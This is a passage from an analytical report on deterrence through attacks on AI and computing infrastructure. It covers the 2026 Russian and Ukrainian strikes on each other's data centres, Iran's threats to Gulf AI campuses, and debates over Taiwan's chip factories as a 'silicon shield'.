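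Iran was also threatening the wrong people, in a sense, because Gulf governments and American companies would suffer most of the damage, but Trump and Israel's leaders would decide whether to attack. Alex Vatanka of the Middle East Institute thinks Tehran hoped that the governments and executives would press Trump to hold back. They may have done so privately, but the UAE has much to lose from a quarrel with Washington, since it depends on Washington for AI chips and cut its AI ties with China to get them. The UAE also can't protect its data centres by showing restraint, because Iran might attack them over a decision made in Washington.

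The clearest change in behaviour is the Emirati plan to disperse and harden the campus. This is deterrence by denial, the opposite of what Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, and it will weaken Iran's threat if the UAE carries it out. The UAE chose protection as soon as the danger became real, even though it is not racing Iran to superintelligence. A state in such a race would have even more reason to do the same.

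For now, however, Iran's leverage may be growing. The two finished buildings have only 4 per cent of the campus's planned capacity, so there was little to destroy when Iran published its video in April. Each new building increases the damage a strike could do, and the first gigawatt of capacity is being built at the site Iran has already marked on a map.

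## Russia and Ukraine's strikes on each other's data centres

In the autumn of 2026, Russia and Ukraine each struck data centres that the other relied on, whereas Iran attacked data centres in countries that had not attacked it. The strikes between Russia and Ukraine are therefore the closest thing to a test of whether mutual vulnerability makes states hold back.

### How the exchange began

Russia started the exchange. Sputnik's *Russia Just Struck the Eyes of NATO's War Machine in Ukraine* (2026), from Russian state media, describes an attack on the De Novo data centre in Kyiv on the night of 17 September. According to Antoniuk's *Kyiv internet providers report major outages after Russian attacks damage data centers* (2026), drones damaged more sites in the city on 23 September, and about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv had trouble getting online. The next night Russia hit equipment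 belonging to the hosting companies CityHost and MiroHost, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia strikes data centers again with Kyiv facing internet outages* (2026). Antoniuk's *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (2026) counts at least six Ukrainian data centres damaged in late September.

Ukraine began to retaliate on 8 October, when its drones hit a data centre at Sasovo, south-east of Moscow. The centre belongs to Yandex, a company often called Russia's Google. Ukraine then hit two more Yandex sites, at Kaluga on 9 October and Vladimir on 11 October. On 14 October its drones hit a site at Balakovo belonging to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. On 18 October they hit one in the St Petersburg area that serves the social network VKontakte. These dates come from ABC News' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services*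 (2026), an Associated Press report.

*Ukraine's Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (Benson, 2026) says that Ukraine had not previously made data centres part of its air campaign against Russian businesses. But both sides had reportedly targeted data centres earlier in the war. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Russia had targeted Ukraine's government data centre in an early cruise missile attack. According to Baxtel, a website about the data-centre industry, Ukraine's drone forces claimed to have hit a data centre in Prymorsk, in occupied Ukrainian territory, some months before the September strikes.

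### The reasons each side gave

Russia's Defence Ministry said on 26 September that Ukrainian data centres "process and transmit intelligence data for the Ukrainian Armed Forces". When Russia hit the De Novo data centre again at the end of September, the ministry said that the centre exchanged internet traffic for the Ukrainian army, according to Sputnik's *Russia Hits De Novo Data Processing Center Working for Ukrainian Military* (2026). The Russian technology site CNews reports a similar justification for a strike on a data centre in Dnipro, which supposedly processed satellite images.

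Some of these sites may have done military work, but the ministry also seemed to want to cut civilians off. Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a 'mandatory digital detox'* (2026) describes a picture of a drone that the ministry posted on 27 September with the caption "Digital detox" and the comment "Mandatory!" The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine's digital infrastructure* (2026) reports that the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, thinks the Kremlin was looking for "alternative defeat mechanisms", or other ways to make Ukraine give in, after setbacks on the battlefield.

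President Zelensky presented the October strikes as retaliation. "We always respond in kind," he told reporters, and said that Russia had attacked Ukraine's data centres and was still doing so. The Russian news site Lenta.ru reported that Rodion Miroshnik, a Russian diplomat, called the Ukrainian strikes terrorism because the Russian sites provided civilian communications and services. The internet providers and hosting companies that Russia had been bombing also provided such services.

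### What Russia lost

The three Yandex sites had a combined capacity of about 115 megawatts, roughly an eighth of what Epoch AI estimates for the computers at Colossus 2. The Moscow Times' *Russia's AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) puts their share of Russian data-centre capacity at about 11 per cent, which implies a national total of about 1 gigawatt. The national grid operator gives a total of 4.2 gigawatts, which would make their share less than 3 per cent. But DIESL points out that much of the larger total is cryptocurrency mining capacity, which can't run a bank or a government service, so the 11 per cent figure is more useful.

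It still overstates the capacity the drones took offline. Sasovo and Vladimir shut down completely, but only part of Kaluga did. Fire Point, the company that makes the drones, says Kaluga is Yandex's largest data centre, with a design capacity of 63 megawatts (Xinhua's *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities* (2026)). If that is right, Sasovo and Vladimir had only about 52 megawatts between them.

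The effects on everyday life were large. Russians had trouble with email, taxis, food deliveries and payments, and Yandex's voice assistant stopped working in some homes. Arbitration courts reportedly cancelled or postponed sessions. Taxi and delivery apps also failed in Kyrgyzstan, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan, which are not fighting in the war.

Yandex had run drills for losing one of its six data centres, but it lost all or part of three in four days. Amazon had made much the same assumption in the Gulf. After the Vladimir strike, Yandex advised its cloud customers not to rely only on switching between its own sites. It also arranged for competitors, including VK Cloud, to take some of those customers. A week later Ukraine hit a data centre belonging to VK, VKontakte's parent company, although VK said all its services kept running (CNews' *Украинские БПЛА ударили по дата-центру VK. Склад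 Ozon тоже атакован* (2026)).

By 11 November, Yandex and other companies had restored most services. Repairing the buildings and equipment will take longer. The Russian newspaper Kommersant estimated up to six months, while most of the experts the Associated Press consulted expected months, if not years. DIESL mentions reports that some of the capacity will never return.

On 10 November Yandex said it had restored access to about 97 per cent of the cloud customer data affected by the strikes and had permanently lost the other 3 per cent. Businesses that had no other copy of the lost data cannot recover it. Yandex Cloud had about 64,000 customers in mid-2026, and in the first days after the strikes the company did not reveal how many were affected.

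### Damage to AI and forecasts about it

Ukraine hit both of the data centres that house Yandex's three AI supercomputers. Two of the supercomputers are at Sasovo, and the third, Galushkin, is at Vladimir. Both sites shut down completely, so the supercomputers must have stopped working for a time. The fires, water or soot may also have ruined their chips, but Yandex had not disclosed any such damage by 12 October, when Antoniuk described the third strike.

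Russia was already far behind in AI before the attacks. The Council on Foreign Relations cites an estimate from a Kremlin-aligned university that Russia trailed the United States and China by as much as three to five years. The Council expects the strikes to have minimal effect on the global race, though they will probably set Russia back further because the supercomputers use Nvidia A100 chips, which sanctions make hard to replace. Mikhail Klimarev, who heads a Russian internet-freedom group, described a much larger effect, telling the Associated Press that the attacks set "Russia far behind in the AI race".

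That is also a forecast, but it is better supported because it depends mainly on Russia's difficulty in buying chips. If the repairs take six months, the delay would match Delaney's minimum for successful sabotage, but it would not change Russia's position much. The loss may matter more for Russian weapons. The Kyiv Independent's *Russian companies seek foreign data center capacity after Ukrainian strikes* (2026) says that Russia had recently announced plans to give developers data on drone attacks for training neural networks.

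Sberbank was still building the data centre that Ukraine struck. Unless the bank had already installed the chips, the attack delayed future computing capacity but interrupted little existing work. The headline of CNA's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data centre in attack on AI ambitions* (2026) makes the strike easy to overrate, because it suggests that Russia lost its leading AI site.

Both sides have reasons to misreport the damage. Ukraine and its drone makers benefit from claims of heavy damage. Phillips OBrien, a historian of strategy, accuses Russia of running an information campaign to play down the attacks (*Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War*, 2026). Yandex's admissions are probably the best evidence available, because a company gains nothing by exaggerating its own losses, but they may leave out the worst damage.

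### Why Russia had more to lose

Ukraine's most important data was largely out of Russia's reach because Ukraine moved data abroad in 2022, much of it to American cloud companies. It has also stored critical data on servers in allied European countries. A Russian strike on a data centre in Kyiv would therefore not necessarily destroy the only copy of a state register.

The services that remained in Ukraine also ran from many fairly small sites, often inside office buildings. Utels, an internet provider, got most of its customers back online within about two hours of the 23 September attack. Two days later, Russia damaged a Datagroup centre, but the company kept its services running from backup sites.

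Other companies fared worse. Cosmonova had to shut down a data centre, which interrupted several television channels. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Photos show aftermath after Russia destroys another data center in Kyiv* (2026) reports that dline.ua lost a site completely, and its *Kyiv Omega Telecom data center shut by Russian strikes* (2026) reports that another closure forced a move to backups. But cutting off the whole country would be far harder. Samuel Bendett, an expert on Russian military technology, said Russia would have to keep hitting a hundred different sites.

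Russia's exposure came partly from its own laws, which require companies to store Russians' personal data on servers inside the country. The policy was meant to protect Russia's digital sovereignty. Sanctions then made foreign cloud services hard to use. DIESL argues that the storage rules and sanctions together gave Yandex and a few other firms a captive market, so much of the economy came to rely on a few large data centres.

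The policy of keeping every copy at home made some sense, because a foreign government can order a cloud company to hand over data or stop serving a customer, and Western sanctions showed that this worry was realistic. But it also leaves every copy within range of the same enemy. Ukraine accepted the opposite risk by storing data abroad, where it must trust its allies not to cut it off.

Serhiy Petrenko, a former head of Yandex's Ukrainian business, estimates that about 80 per cent of Russia's data centres are in Moscow and the surrounding region, where Ukrainian drones can reach them. The sites that Ukraine hit in October were all in other regions. If Petrenko is right, Ukraine could still threaten far more damage than it has done, although Moscow's air defences may make such strikes harder.

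The Russian state may be less exposed than the public. DIESL found that only about 5 per cent of the Russian public-sector web domains it examined depended directly on Yandex for email or content delivery, though it may have missed indirect links. So the strikes mostly punished users of taxis and banking apps, who have little say over the war.

### Russia's countermeasures

The Russian government has concentrated on keeping its own systems running. On 2 November President Putin ordered data centres to reserve 10 per cent of their capacity for state use. A new commission can claim this capacity, and the owners must then provide it within 24 hours (Hyatt, 2026, *Putin orders Russian data centers to reserve capacity*).

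Kommersant reports that customers already use nearly 90 per cent of the cloud capacity available in Russia. If the reserve is taken from the remaining tenth, private companies will have almost no spare capacity to use after another strike. Kommersant earlier reported that the loss of Yandex's 115 megawatts had worsened shortages of hardware and electricity in a market where demand was 150 to 200 megawatts.

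Better air defence would help all users, but Nick Reiners of the consultancy Eurasia Group says Russia doesn't have enough air defences for such a big country. The digital ministry has talked to the Defence Ministry about protecting Yandex's sites, and DIESL reports that operators are buying anti-drone equipment themselves. The digital ministry has also proposed underground data centres with camouflage and drone defences, though these would be slow to build, as the American comparison suggests.

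Companies have found a quicker remedy in foreign data centres, and demand for space in them has risen, especially in Kazakhstan. Some Russian firms have started moving services there, while others only want a backup. The storage law limits what they can move because it requires Russians' personal data to be kept on a server in Russia, but a second copy abroad would survive a drone attack. Yandex has also changed its terms of service so that it is not liable for failures caused by drone strikes.

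Russia responded to the vulnerability of its data centres with measures to protect them, as the Emirates did after Iran's attacks. None of Russia's measures involves sparing Ukrainian data centres. Zelensky likewise announced extra protection for Ukraine's data centres on 25 September.

### Whether exposure prevented the first strikes

Myronyshena (2026), in *Why Russia's war on Ukraine's data centers could backfire on Moscow*, quotes a Russian pro-war commentator who says that both countries had treated data centres as an informal red line. He says that Putin "simply decided to make the first move now" and that this freed Ukraine to do the same. If he is right, their shared vulnerability may have deterred both sides from striking data centres for more than four years.

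But one commentator's opinion is weak evidence for that. The 2022 attack on Ukraine's government data centre and Ukraine's claim about Prymorsk don't fit a strict red line. The two armies may have preferred other targets. Russia has bombed Ukraine's power grid heavily, and blackouts disrupt data centres along with everything else.

Russia attacked first in September, even though it had more to lose. Tetiana Trach, who studies Russia at the Institute for the Study of War, says the country "appears willing to accept this risk".

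A small calculation shows how that can be rational. Suppose that a Russian strike does harm $U$ to Ukraine and that retaliation would do harm $R$ to Russia. Let $p$ be the amount by which the strike raises the chance of retaliation, and let $v$ be the value that Russian leaders put on each unit of harm to Ukraine. The strike looks worthwhile to them if

$$vU > pR.$$

If $U$ is 10, $R$ is 30 and $p$ is 0.8, then $v$ must exceed 2.4. Leaders whose offensives have failed may value pressure on Ukraine that highly. They may also have underestimated $R$, since even Yandex hadn't planned for the loss of three sites. They are very unlikely to have thought Ukraine couldn't retaliate, because it was already hitting Russian oil refineries and warehouses.

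Ukraine may not have made its threat clear in time. Hyatt describes the October strikes as fulfilling a threat by Zelensky to answer attacks on Ukraine's internet infrastructure. Zelensky made that threat when Russia's campaign was already under way, and there is no well-known Ukrainian warning about data centres from before it started. Russia therefore had to guess how Ukraine would respond, although the response was easy to predict.

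### Whether retaliation reduced later strikes

Russia continued its strikes after the VKontakte strike. The next day, 19 October, a Russian ballistic missile destroyed a Datagroup data centre, which the company said it could not restore (The New Voice of Ukraine's *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center* (2026)). Russian sources reported further strikes in November and December, including one on the server rooms of MKM Telecom (Argumenty i Fakty) and one in Vyshhorod, near Kyiv (Zvezda, the Russian military's television channel).

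| Date in 2026 | Attacker | Target | Reported result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17–18 September | Russia | De Novo, Kyiv | Extent of damage unclear | Sputnik |
| 23 September | Russia | Utels and other providers, Kyiv | Internet problems for 100,000 households | Antoniuk |
| 24 September | Russia | CityHost and MiroHost, Kyiv | Damage to equipment | The New Voice of Ukraine |
| 25 September | Russia | Datagroup, Kyiv | Services continued from backups | Meduza |
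| 26 September | Russia | Cosmonova, Kyiv | Shutdown and interrupted broadcasts | Meduza |
| 29–30 September | Russia | De Novo, Kyiv | Russian claim of a second hit | Sputnik |
| By 1 October | Russia | dline.ua, Kyiv | Total loss | The New Voice of Ukraine |
| By 6 October | Russia | Omega Telecom, Kyiv | Closure | The New Voice of Ukraine |
| 8 October | Ukraine | Yandex, Sasovo | Complete shutdown | Benson |
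| 9 October | Ukraine | Yandex, Kaluga | Partial shutdown | Benson |
| 11 October | Ukraine | Yandex, Vladimir | Complete shutdown | Benson |
| 14 October | Ukraine | Sberbank, Balakovo | Damage to an unfinished site, extent unclear | ABC News |
| 16 October | Ukraine | Yandex, Vladimir | Second attack, result unclear | Hyatt |
| 18 October | Ukraine | VKontakte, St Petersburg area | Services normal, according to VK | CNews |
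| 19 October | Russia | Datagroup | Total loss | The New Voice of Ukraine |
| By 22 November | Russia | MKM Telecom | Russian claim of a hit | Argumenty i Fakty |
| By 2 December | Russia | Data centre in Dnipro | Russian claim of a hit | CNews |
| By 3 December | Russia | Data centre in Vyshhorod | Russian claim of a hit | Zvezda |

The dates give some support to the idea that Ukraine's retaliation slowed Russia's attacks. Russia attacked eight times in the 20 days before Ukraine's first strike on Yandex, or nearly three times a week, and four times in the eight weeks afterwards, or about once a fortnight.

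But other explanations are at least as good. Russia may have already hit the easiest targets in Kyiv, and it stepped up its attacks on the power grid as winter approached. Journalists also pay less attention to the tenth attack than to the first, so the record of later strikes is probably less complete. This applies to Ukraine's strikes too. The table lists none after 18 October, but Hyatt wrote in early November that Ukraine had continued to target Russian data centres.

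The inequality above suggests why retaliation might have achieved little. Once Ukraine was regularly attacking Russian data centres, refineries and warehouses, another Russian strike barely raised the chance of another Ukrainian one. If $p$ falls from 0.8 to 0.1, $v$ only has to exceed 0.3. Retaliation discourages an enemy who believes it will end if they stop attacking. Zelensky's talk of responding in kind hinted at a bargain of this kind, but he does not seem to have offered it publicly, and Russia had little reason to expect Ukraine to leave the rest of the Russian economy alone.

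### The energy ceasefire

A negotiated limit might have restrained the strikes where threats had failed. President Trump twice announced that Russia and Ukraine had agreed to stop attacking each other's energy sites. After the first announcement, in September, the Financial Times reported that Moscow had not agreed to any deal, according to Meduza's *Trump announced an 'energy ceasefire' between Russia and Ukraine* (2026). He made the second on 11 October, the day Ukraine hit Vladimir. His post gave no details except that the ceasefire took effect immediately, and added "Do not break it!" (AsiaOne's *Trump says Russia and Ukraine agree to an 'energy ceasefire'* (2026)).

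Nothing made public suggests that the ceasefire covered data centres. Kyiv supported the ceasefire, though the announcement surprised it, while Moscow stayed silent (The Irish Times' *Ukraine backs Trump's energy 'ceasefire'. But is Russia on board?* (2026)). Ukraine struck Sberbank's site three days after the announcement, so it evidently did not feel obliged to spare data centres. It may also have thought the ceasefire had already failed, because Russia had attacked energy sites after Trump's statement. Those attacks were continuing in late November, according to Euronews' *Russian drone strikes hit Ukraine's energy, rail and civilian infrastructure, causing deaths* (2026).

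A lasting ceasefire would have helped data centres even without mentioning them, since most need the public grid. Zvezda's report on Vyshhorod also describes damage to a 330-kilovolt substation. Atalan argues in *Is an Energy Truce Viable in the Ukraine War?* (2026) that a truce can last only if it has a narrow list of protected sites, independent satellite checks and graduated responses to violations.

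That scheme would suit Russia's data centres better than Ukraine's. Yandex's campuses are easy to list and to see from space. Many Ukrainian centres share office buildings with other tenants, so Ukraine would have to tell Russia exactly where they were. Russia could then use the list for targeting if the truce collapsed.

### Why wartime is a weak test

The lack of restraint in this war is weaker evidence about peacetime than it might seem. A country that bombs a rival's data centre in peacetime risks starting a war. Russia was already at war, so it had little more to lose by adding data centres to its targets. The United States and China would have to weigh everything they could lose in a war with each other, which gives each a much stronger reason to leave the other's sites alone.

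An attack in peacetime would also stand out. Russian leaders had to distinguish the strikes on Yandex from many other Ukrainian attacks on their economy and work out which of their own actions had provoked them. If the two countries had been at peace, it would have been obvious which action had provoked the strikes, and stopping it could have ended the exchange.

Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, shut down the sites of Russia's best-known AI supercomputers, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. This is some evidence against the fear that any attack on a nuclear state's AI infrastructure would bring a nuclear response. But Ukraine had already bombed Russian air bases and refineries without provoking one, so Russia had less reason to see the attacks on Yandex as the start of something worse. An unexpected attack on Colossus 2 would be much more alarming.

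The exchange did not test the hardest parts of MAIM. Neither country was trying to stop the other from building a superintelligence, and neither had to detect a secret project, decide whether a training run had become dangerous or prove who had attacked. The difficulty of those tasks could make deterrence fail in peacetime, even if fear of war made both sides more cautious.

The strikes may still make peacetime attacks more likely by making them seem normal. Yury Kolotaev, a political scientist at St Petersburg State University, told Lenta.ru that Iran's attacks on Amazon may have influenced the choice of targets in this war. OBrien expects data centres to become targets "in conflicts short of war" as governments learn how much depends on them. Neither Russia nor Ukraine has tested that prediction, but other armed forces can now study attacks on data centres from two wars in one year.

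## Taiwan's chip factories as a restraint on war

China depends on Taiwan's factories, which make chips for Chinese companies as well as American ones, whereas Russia did not depend on the data centres it bombed in Kyiv. Taiwan governs itself, but China regards it as Chinese territory and has not ruled out taking it by force. The "silicon shield" is the idea that the factories protect the island. It combines two claims: that China won't attack because it would lose the chips, and that the United States will defend Taiwan because it needs them.

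The journalist Craig Addison set out the idea that chip factories protect Taiwan in the International Herald Tribune in September 2000. The Casimir Pulaski Foundation's *180 kilometers that shape the global economy* credits his 2001 book with popularising the term "silicon shield". Addison originally argued mostly that the United States would help defend Taiwan because of its chips. McKinney (2024), in *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence*, compares this with the American interest in Kuwait's oil, and adds that by 2021 China had come to need Taiwan's chips too. The comparison is not very reassuring, because the United States fought for Kuwait in 1991 only after Iraq had invaded it.

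### How much comes from Taiwan

TSMC has nearly three-quarters of the whole foundry market, and its position in advanced chips is even stronger. *Beyond the Silicon Shield* (2026) estimates that Taiwan makes about a fifth of the world's chips but has 90 to 92 per cent of the capacity for advanced logic chips, which do calculations rather than store data. The paper counts a manufacturing process as advanced if it is labelled below 10 nanometres (a smaller number means a newer process).

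That category includes processes several years old, and TSMC has more competition in the newest one. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung both had 2-nanometre products on the market in early 2026, before TSMC's first was due. But the AI chips now on sale mostly use slightly older processes. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) reports that AI orders kept TSMC's 3-, 4- and 5-nanometre lines fully booked. A customer who lost TSMC would struggle to find another manufacturer with spare capacity.

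Dependence on TSMC is also growing, despite years of government efforts to spread production more widely. The company's share of the foundry market rose from 64.4 per cent in 2024 to 69.9 per cent in 2025, according to Focus Taiwan, and has kept rising since.

Michèle Flournoy, a former American defence official, said in 2023 that destroying TSMC would cost the world economy $2 trillion in the first year. Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost about $10 trillion, a tenth of world output. It expected such a war to shrink China's economy by nearly 17 per cent and America's by about 7. These are rough guesses about an event with no precedent, but they suggest that chips are only part of what China would lose.

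### Why a captured factory might produce nothing

Countries could once get scarce materials by conquest. Japan seized the oil fields of what is now Indonesia in the Second World War, and those fields could produce oil under any owner. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) argues that chip factories are different because no country controls everything they need.

TSMC's most advanced lines use ASML's EUV machines, which need light sources from Trumpf and optics from Zeiss, both German companies. Japan supplies specialised chemicals, including the light-sensitive coatings that take the printed pattern. The software for designing chips is mostly American. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* adds three American toolmakers, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, whose machines deposit extremely thin layers of material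 and find tiny defects. If China took the island, Washington could bar these companies from supplying parts or repairs, and the lines would gradually stop working.

Running the factories also takes tacit knowledge, which engineers learn by practice and can't simply write down. *Evaluating Taiwan's Tactics* therefore considers evacuating key staff by boat as one way to deny China the industry. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said that "nobody can control TSMC by force".

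McKinney thinks this is too confident. Chinese engineers have already surprised foreign experts with what they can make using an older generation of lithography machines, and he expects they would eventually get captured factories working well enough. Pham and Scholten cite assessments that China won't have a working EUV machine of its own before 2030. So the factories would probably stand idle for years, but a government that plans decades ahead might accept that.

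Pham and Scholten conclude that China would have more reason to invade if TSMC could make advanced chips from Taiwanese inputs alone, because it could take over the world's best chip factories and run them. In their view, TSMC and its Dutch, German, Japanese and American suppliers protect Taiwan in combination. This protection works only if the suppliers' governments would all cut China off, and Pham and Scholten worry that American tariff threats are straining the alliance.

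### The "broken nest" proposal

In *Broken Nest*, McKinney and Harris (2021) wanted to remove any doubt about what China would capture. They thought American military threats were losing credibility. A Chinese analyst with naval connections had told them that China's forces aimed to complete an invasion in 14 hours and expected the United States and Japan to need 24 hours to respond. They therefore looked for a punishment that would make China regret even a successful invasion.

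McKinney and Harris mainly suggested that Taiwan should plan to destroy TSMC's factories if China invaded. China then made only 6 per cent of the chips it used, so its high-tech industry would stall during the war. The name "broken nest" comes from a Chinese proverb that asks how any egg can stay whole beneath a broken nest. As a precedent, they cited Sweden's threat to destroy its iron ore mines during the Second World War, which was meant to discourage a German attack. They thought Taiwan's threat would be stronger if it also prepared to fire missiles at chip factories on the mainland.

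They didn't expect the threat to be enough by itself, so they combined it with sanctions, preparations for guerrilla warfare and an assurance from Washington that it would not support Taiwanese independence. The assurance matters because a Chinese government that thought it was losing Taiwan for good would have less reason to wait.

Carrying out a threat to destroy its chip factories would hurt Taiwan and would not drive the invaders out. The chip industry accounts for 15 per cent of Taiwan's output, according to Asia Times, and a government facing defeat might prefer to preserve it for after the war. McKinney and Harris suggested an automatic mechanism that would destroy the factories once an invasion was confirmed. This would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could destroy the island's most valuable industry.

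Taiwanese officials publicly rejected the idea. In October 2022, the head of Taiwan's security bureau said there was no need to blow up TSMC, because the factories would not run without foreign supplies. In May 2023, the defence minister said Taiwan would not let the United States do so. McKinney blames much of the hostility on Chinese disinformation, which presented the proposal as an American plot and left out that it applied only after an invasion.

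Some of the objections are valid and do not depend on disinformation. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that people may be less willing to fight for Taiwan if they think their main ally intends to wreck it. The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* points out that Taiwan's own forces need advanced chips for their missiles, and favours a chip embargo on China. *Evaluating Taiwan's Tactics* concludes that a threat to demolish the factories has limited credibility, and considers quiet damage to key equipment a more believable last resort. The public rejections further weakened the proposal, since China has little reason to fear a threat that Taiwan's leaders have promised not to carry out.

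### Switching the machines off remotely

In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML could remotely disable its EUV machines in Taiwan, and that the Dutch government had run exercises on doing so. Taiwan's technology minister implied that the command could be sent over the internet.

McKinney sees this as a cleaner version of his own proposal. One command could stop all the machines almost at once, with less danger of an accident. He also thinks that involving a foreign company and government makes the threat more credible. That seems right, because the Dutch would not be destroying their own main industry, though they would still have to worry about Chinese retaliation.

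The obvious weakness of a remote shutdown is its reliance on communications. Fifteen fibre-optic cables connect Taiwan to the internet, and China could cut them before landing any troops. McKinney thought in 2024 that Taiwan's satellite links were an inadequate substitute. A machine that needed regular authorisation to keep running would avoid this problem, but it would also stop whenever an earthquake broke the cables.

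Disabling a machine may also be easier to undo than blowing it up. This would suit Taiwan, which could restart production if it won. But McKinney argues that the deterrent is strongest when nobody can reverse the damage, and a Chinese leader might gamble that engineers would bypass a software lock or that ASML would eventually agree to lift it.

### How much chips matter to Beijing

The Council on Foreign Relations makes a more basic objection to the shield. China wanted Taiwan long before the island made chips and would want it just as much if it were poor and agricultural. If China's leaders decide to use force, they will already have accepted the economic consequences.

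McKinney answers that China has had the same aim for 75 years without invading, because the likely harm to itself has always looked too great. Chips can add to that harm without being the reason China wants Taiwan. As evidence that some influential Chinese think about the factories in this context, he cites the economist Chen Wenling, who called in 2022 for China to seize TSMC. According to Domino Theory's *The Feedback Loop Driving the Taiwan Crisis*, she meant this as a response to Western sanctions. But Chen described the factories as a prize, which would make them a reason to invade. Her remarks therefore support the case for threatening to disable the factories more than they support the idea that the factories shield Taiwan.

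McKinney thinks the threat to disable the factories improves deterrence only at the margin, which is a sensible estimate. The prospect of losing the chips might stop a leader who was close to undecided, but probably not one prepared to lose a sixth of the economy.

Taiwan's chip factories are also less of a deterrent to pressure short of invasion. Collins and Erickson (2023) ask in *Silicon Hegemon* whether China could take over Taiwan's chip industry without invading. Pham and Scholten accept that supply chains deter a full-scale war better than they deter a blockade or political pressure. A blockade would leave the factories standing and the engineers in place, so China could hope to get both in a settlement.

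American export controls have weakened the shield's restraint on China, because a war can't deprive China of chips it is already forbidden to buy. McKinney thinks supporters of the controls have overlooked this. The Trump administration has since relaxed some of the controls and cleared sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to about ten Chinese companies, which gives China a little more to lose in a war.

### When a shortage would help China

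The controls may even give China a reason to attack. *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) suggests that if Chinese leaders thought the United States was about to gain a permanent lead in AI, they might try to take Taiwan partly to cut off America's supply of advanced chips. Xi Jinping has ordered the armed forces to be ready to invade by 2027, around the time some American AI executives expect AGI.

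Suppose that American companies install 100 units of AI chips a year, 90 of them from Taiwan, and Chinese companies install 20, 5 of them from Taiwan. If chips last four years, the Americans have 400 units in use and the Chinese 80. Once Taiwan's factories stop, the Americans can install only 10 units a year and the Chinese 15. After three years the Americans are still ahead, by 130 units to 65, but after four years the Chinese lead by 60 to 40.

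These numbers are invented, though the starting ratio of five to one is close to an estimate quoted by Pham and Scholten that the United States has 74 per cent of high-end AI computing power and China 15. In practice, American companies would keep old chips running for longer, so China might need well over four years to overtake them, but it would suffer the harm from the war immediately. An attack on Taiwan would therefore be a poor way to stop an American project close to superintelligence, because the developer would still have its existing chips. An attack makes more sense for a government that expects a long race and thinks it is losing.

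A threat to destroy the factories would not deter a government that wanted them destroyed. In a blog post described in Tom's Hardware's *Semiconductor analyst theorizes that China wants to destroy TSMC*, the analyst Claus Assholm speculates that China may want this outcome. There is no public evidence that China has such a plan.

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick don't predict an attack either. They expect politics to matter most in any decision about Taiwan and list reasons for Xi to be cautious, including a fragile economy, corruption scandals in the armed forces and possible doubts that AGI is close.

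### New factories in Arizona

TSMC is meanwhile making the United States less dependent on Taiwan. On 4 December 2026 it began building its fifth factory near Phoenix, Arizona. *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure* (Deutscher, 2026) reported a new $100 billion commitment on top of the $265 billion already promised. But TSMC said its total was still $265 billion, after President Trump had said it was $365 billion (Focal News, *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Phoenix Fab*, 2026). The extra $100 billion seems to be a commitment that TSMC had already announced in July (EconoTimes, *TSMC Schedules Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase; Second Fab Targets 2027 3-Nanometer Output*, 2026).

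TSMC plans to have 12 factories in Arizona, at least two of them for packaging. It already makes 4-nanometre chips there and aims to start 3-nanometre production in the third quarter of 2027. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick noted in 2025 that chips made in Arizona still had to go back to Taiwan for advanced packaging. They thought the United States was unlikely to gain any meaningful independence before 2030.

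As that independence grows, the American half of the shield should weaken. Pham and Scholten expect the United States to become less willing to pay for Taiwan's defence once it can get enough chips elsewhere. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick note that China would also gain less by cutting off Taiwan's chips, so it could be tempted to act before the new factories are ready. The most dangerous time would then be the next few years, while American dependence is visibly ending but not yet over.

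Even now, US dependence on Taiwan's chips doesn't guarantee American help. Bernard and Feith argue that recent progress in AI has made Taiwan much more valuable to the United States, but Brookings' *A strategy for staying out* emphasises that China's military build-up has also made the island far more costly and risky to defend. Goldstein's *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap* (2026) warns that the shield could become a trap for Americans. A US government that can't do without Taiwan's chips might press Taipei to make concessions rather than fight a war that would stop production.

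Taiwan's government has tried to keep most chip production at home while investing in America. In October 2025 its vice-premier, Cheng Li-chiun, rejected an American suggestion to split chip production equally between the two countries. Three months later, under a trade agreement described in the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*, Taiwanese companies promised to invest $250 billion in American chip and AI industries. The Stimson Center thinks closer business ties could strengthen the shield. That is possible if the American factories continue to rely on research and engineers in Taiwan, but less likely if they can eventually operate without them.

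Confidence in the shield may have done harm. Defense Priorities, an American think tank that favours military restraint, suggests that it helped to keep Taiwan's defence spending low. Taipei Times (2025) argued that TSMC was not the island's "shield of last resort" and that Taiwan should rely on its armed forces, alliances and democracy. Campbell (2026) writes in *How Taiwan Is Turning Tech Supremacy Into a Security Shield* that Taiwan now hopes drones as well as chips will deter China.

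### Whether trade prevents war

The silicon shield is a special case of an old theory that countries which trade with each other are less likely to fight. The theory is hard to test because friendly countries trade more anyway. *The “Peace Dividend” of International Trade* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem using data from 1962 to 2014. Improvements in air transport increased trade most between countries that are far apart by sea but much closer by air. Lithuania and Iraq, for example, are 14,000 kilometres apart by ship and less than 3,000 by air. Since geography rather than friendship determined which countries gained most, the researchers could measure how the extra trade affected the risk of conflict.

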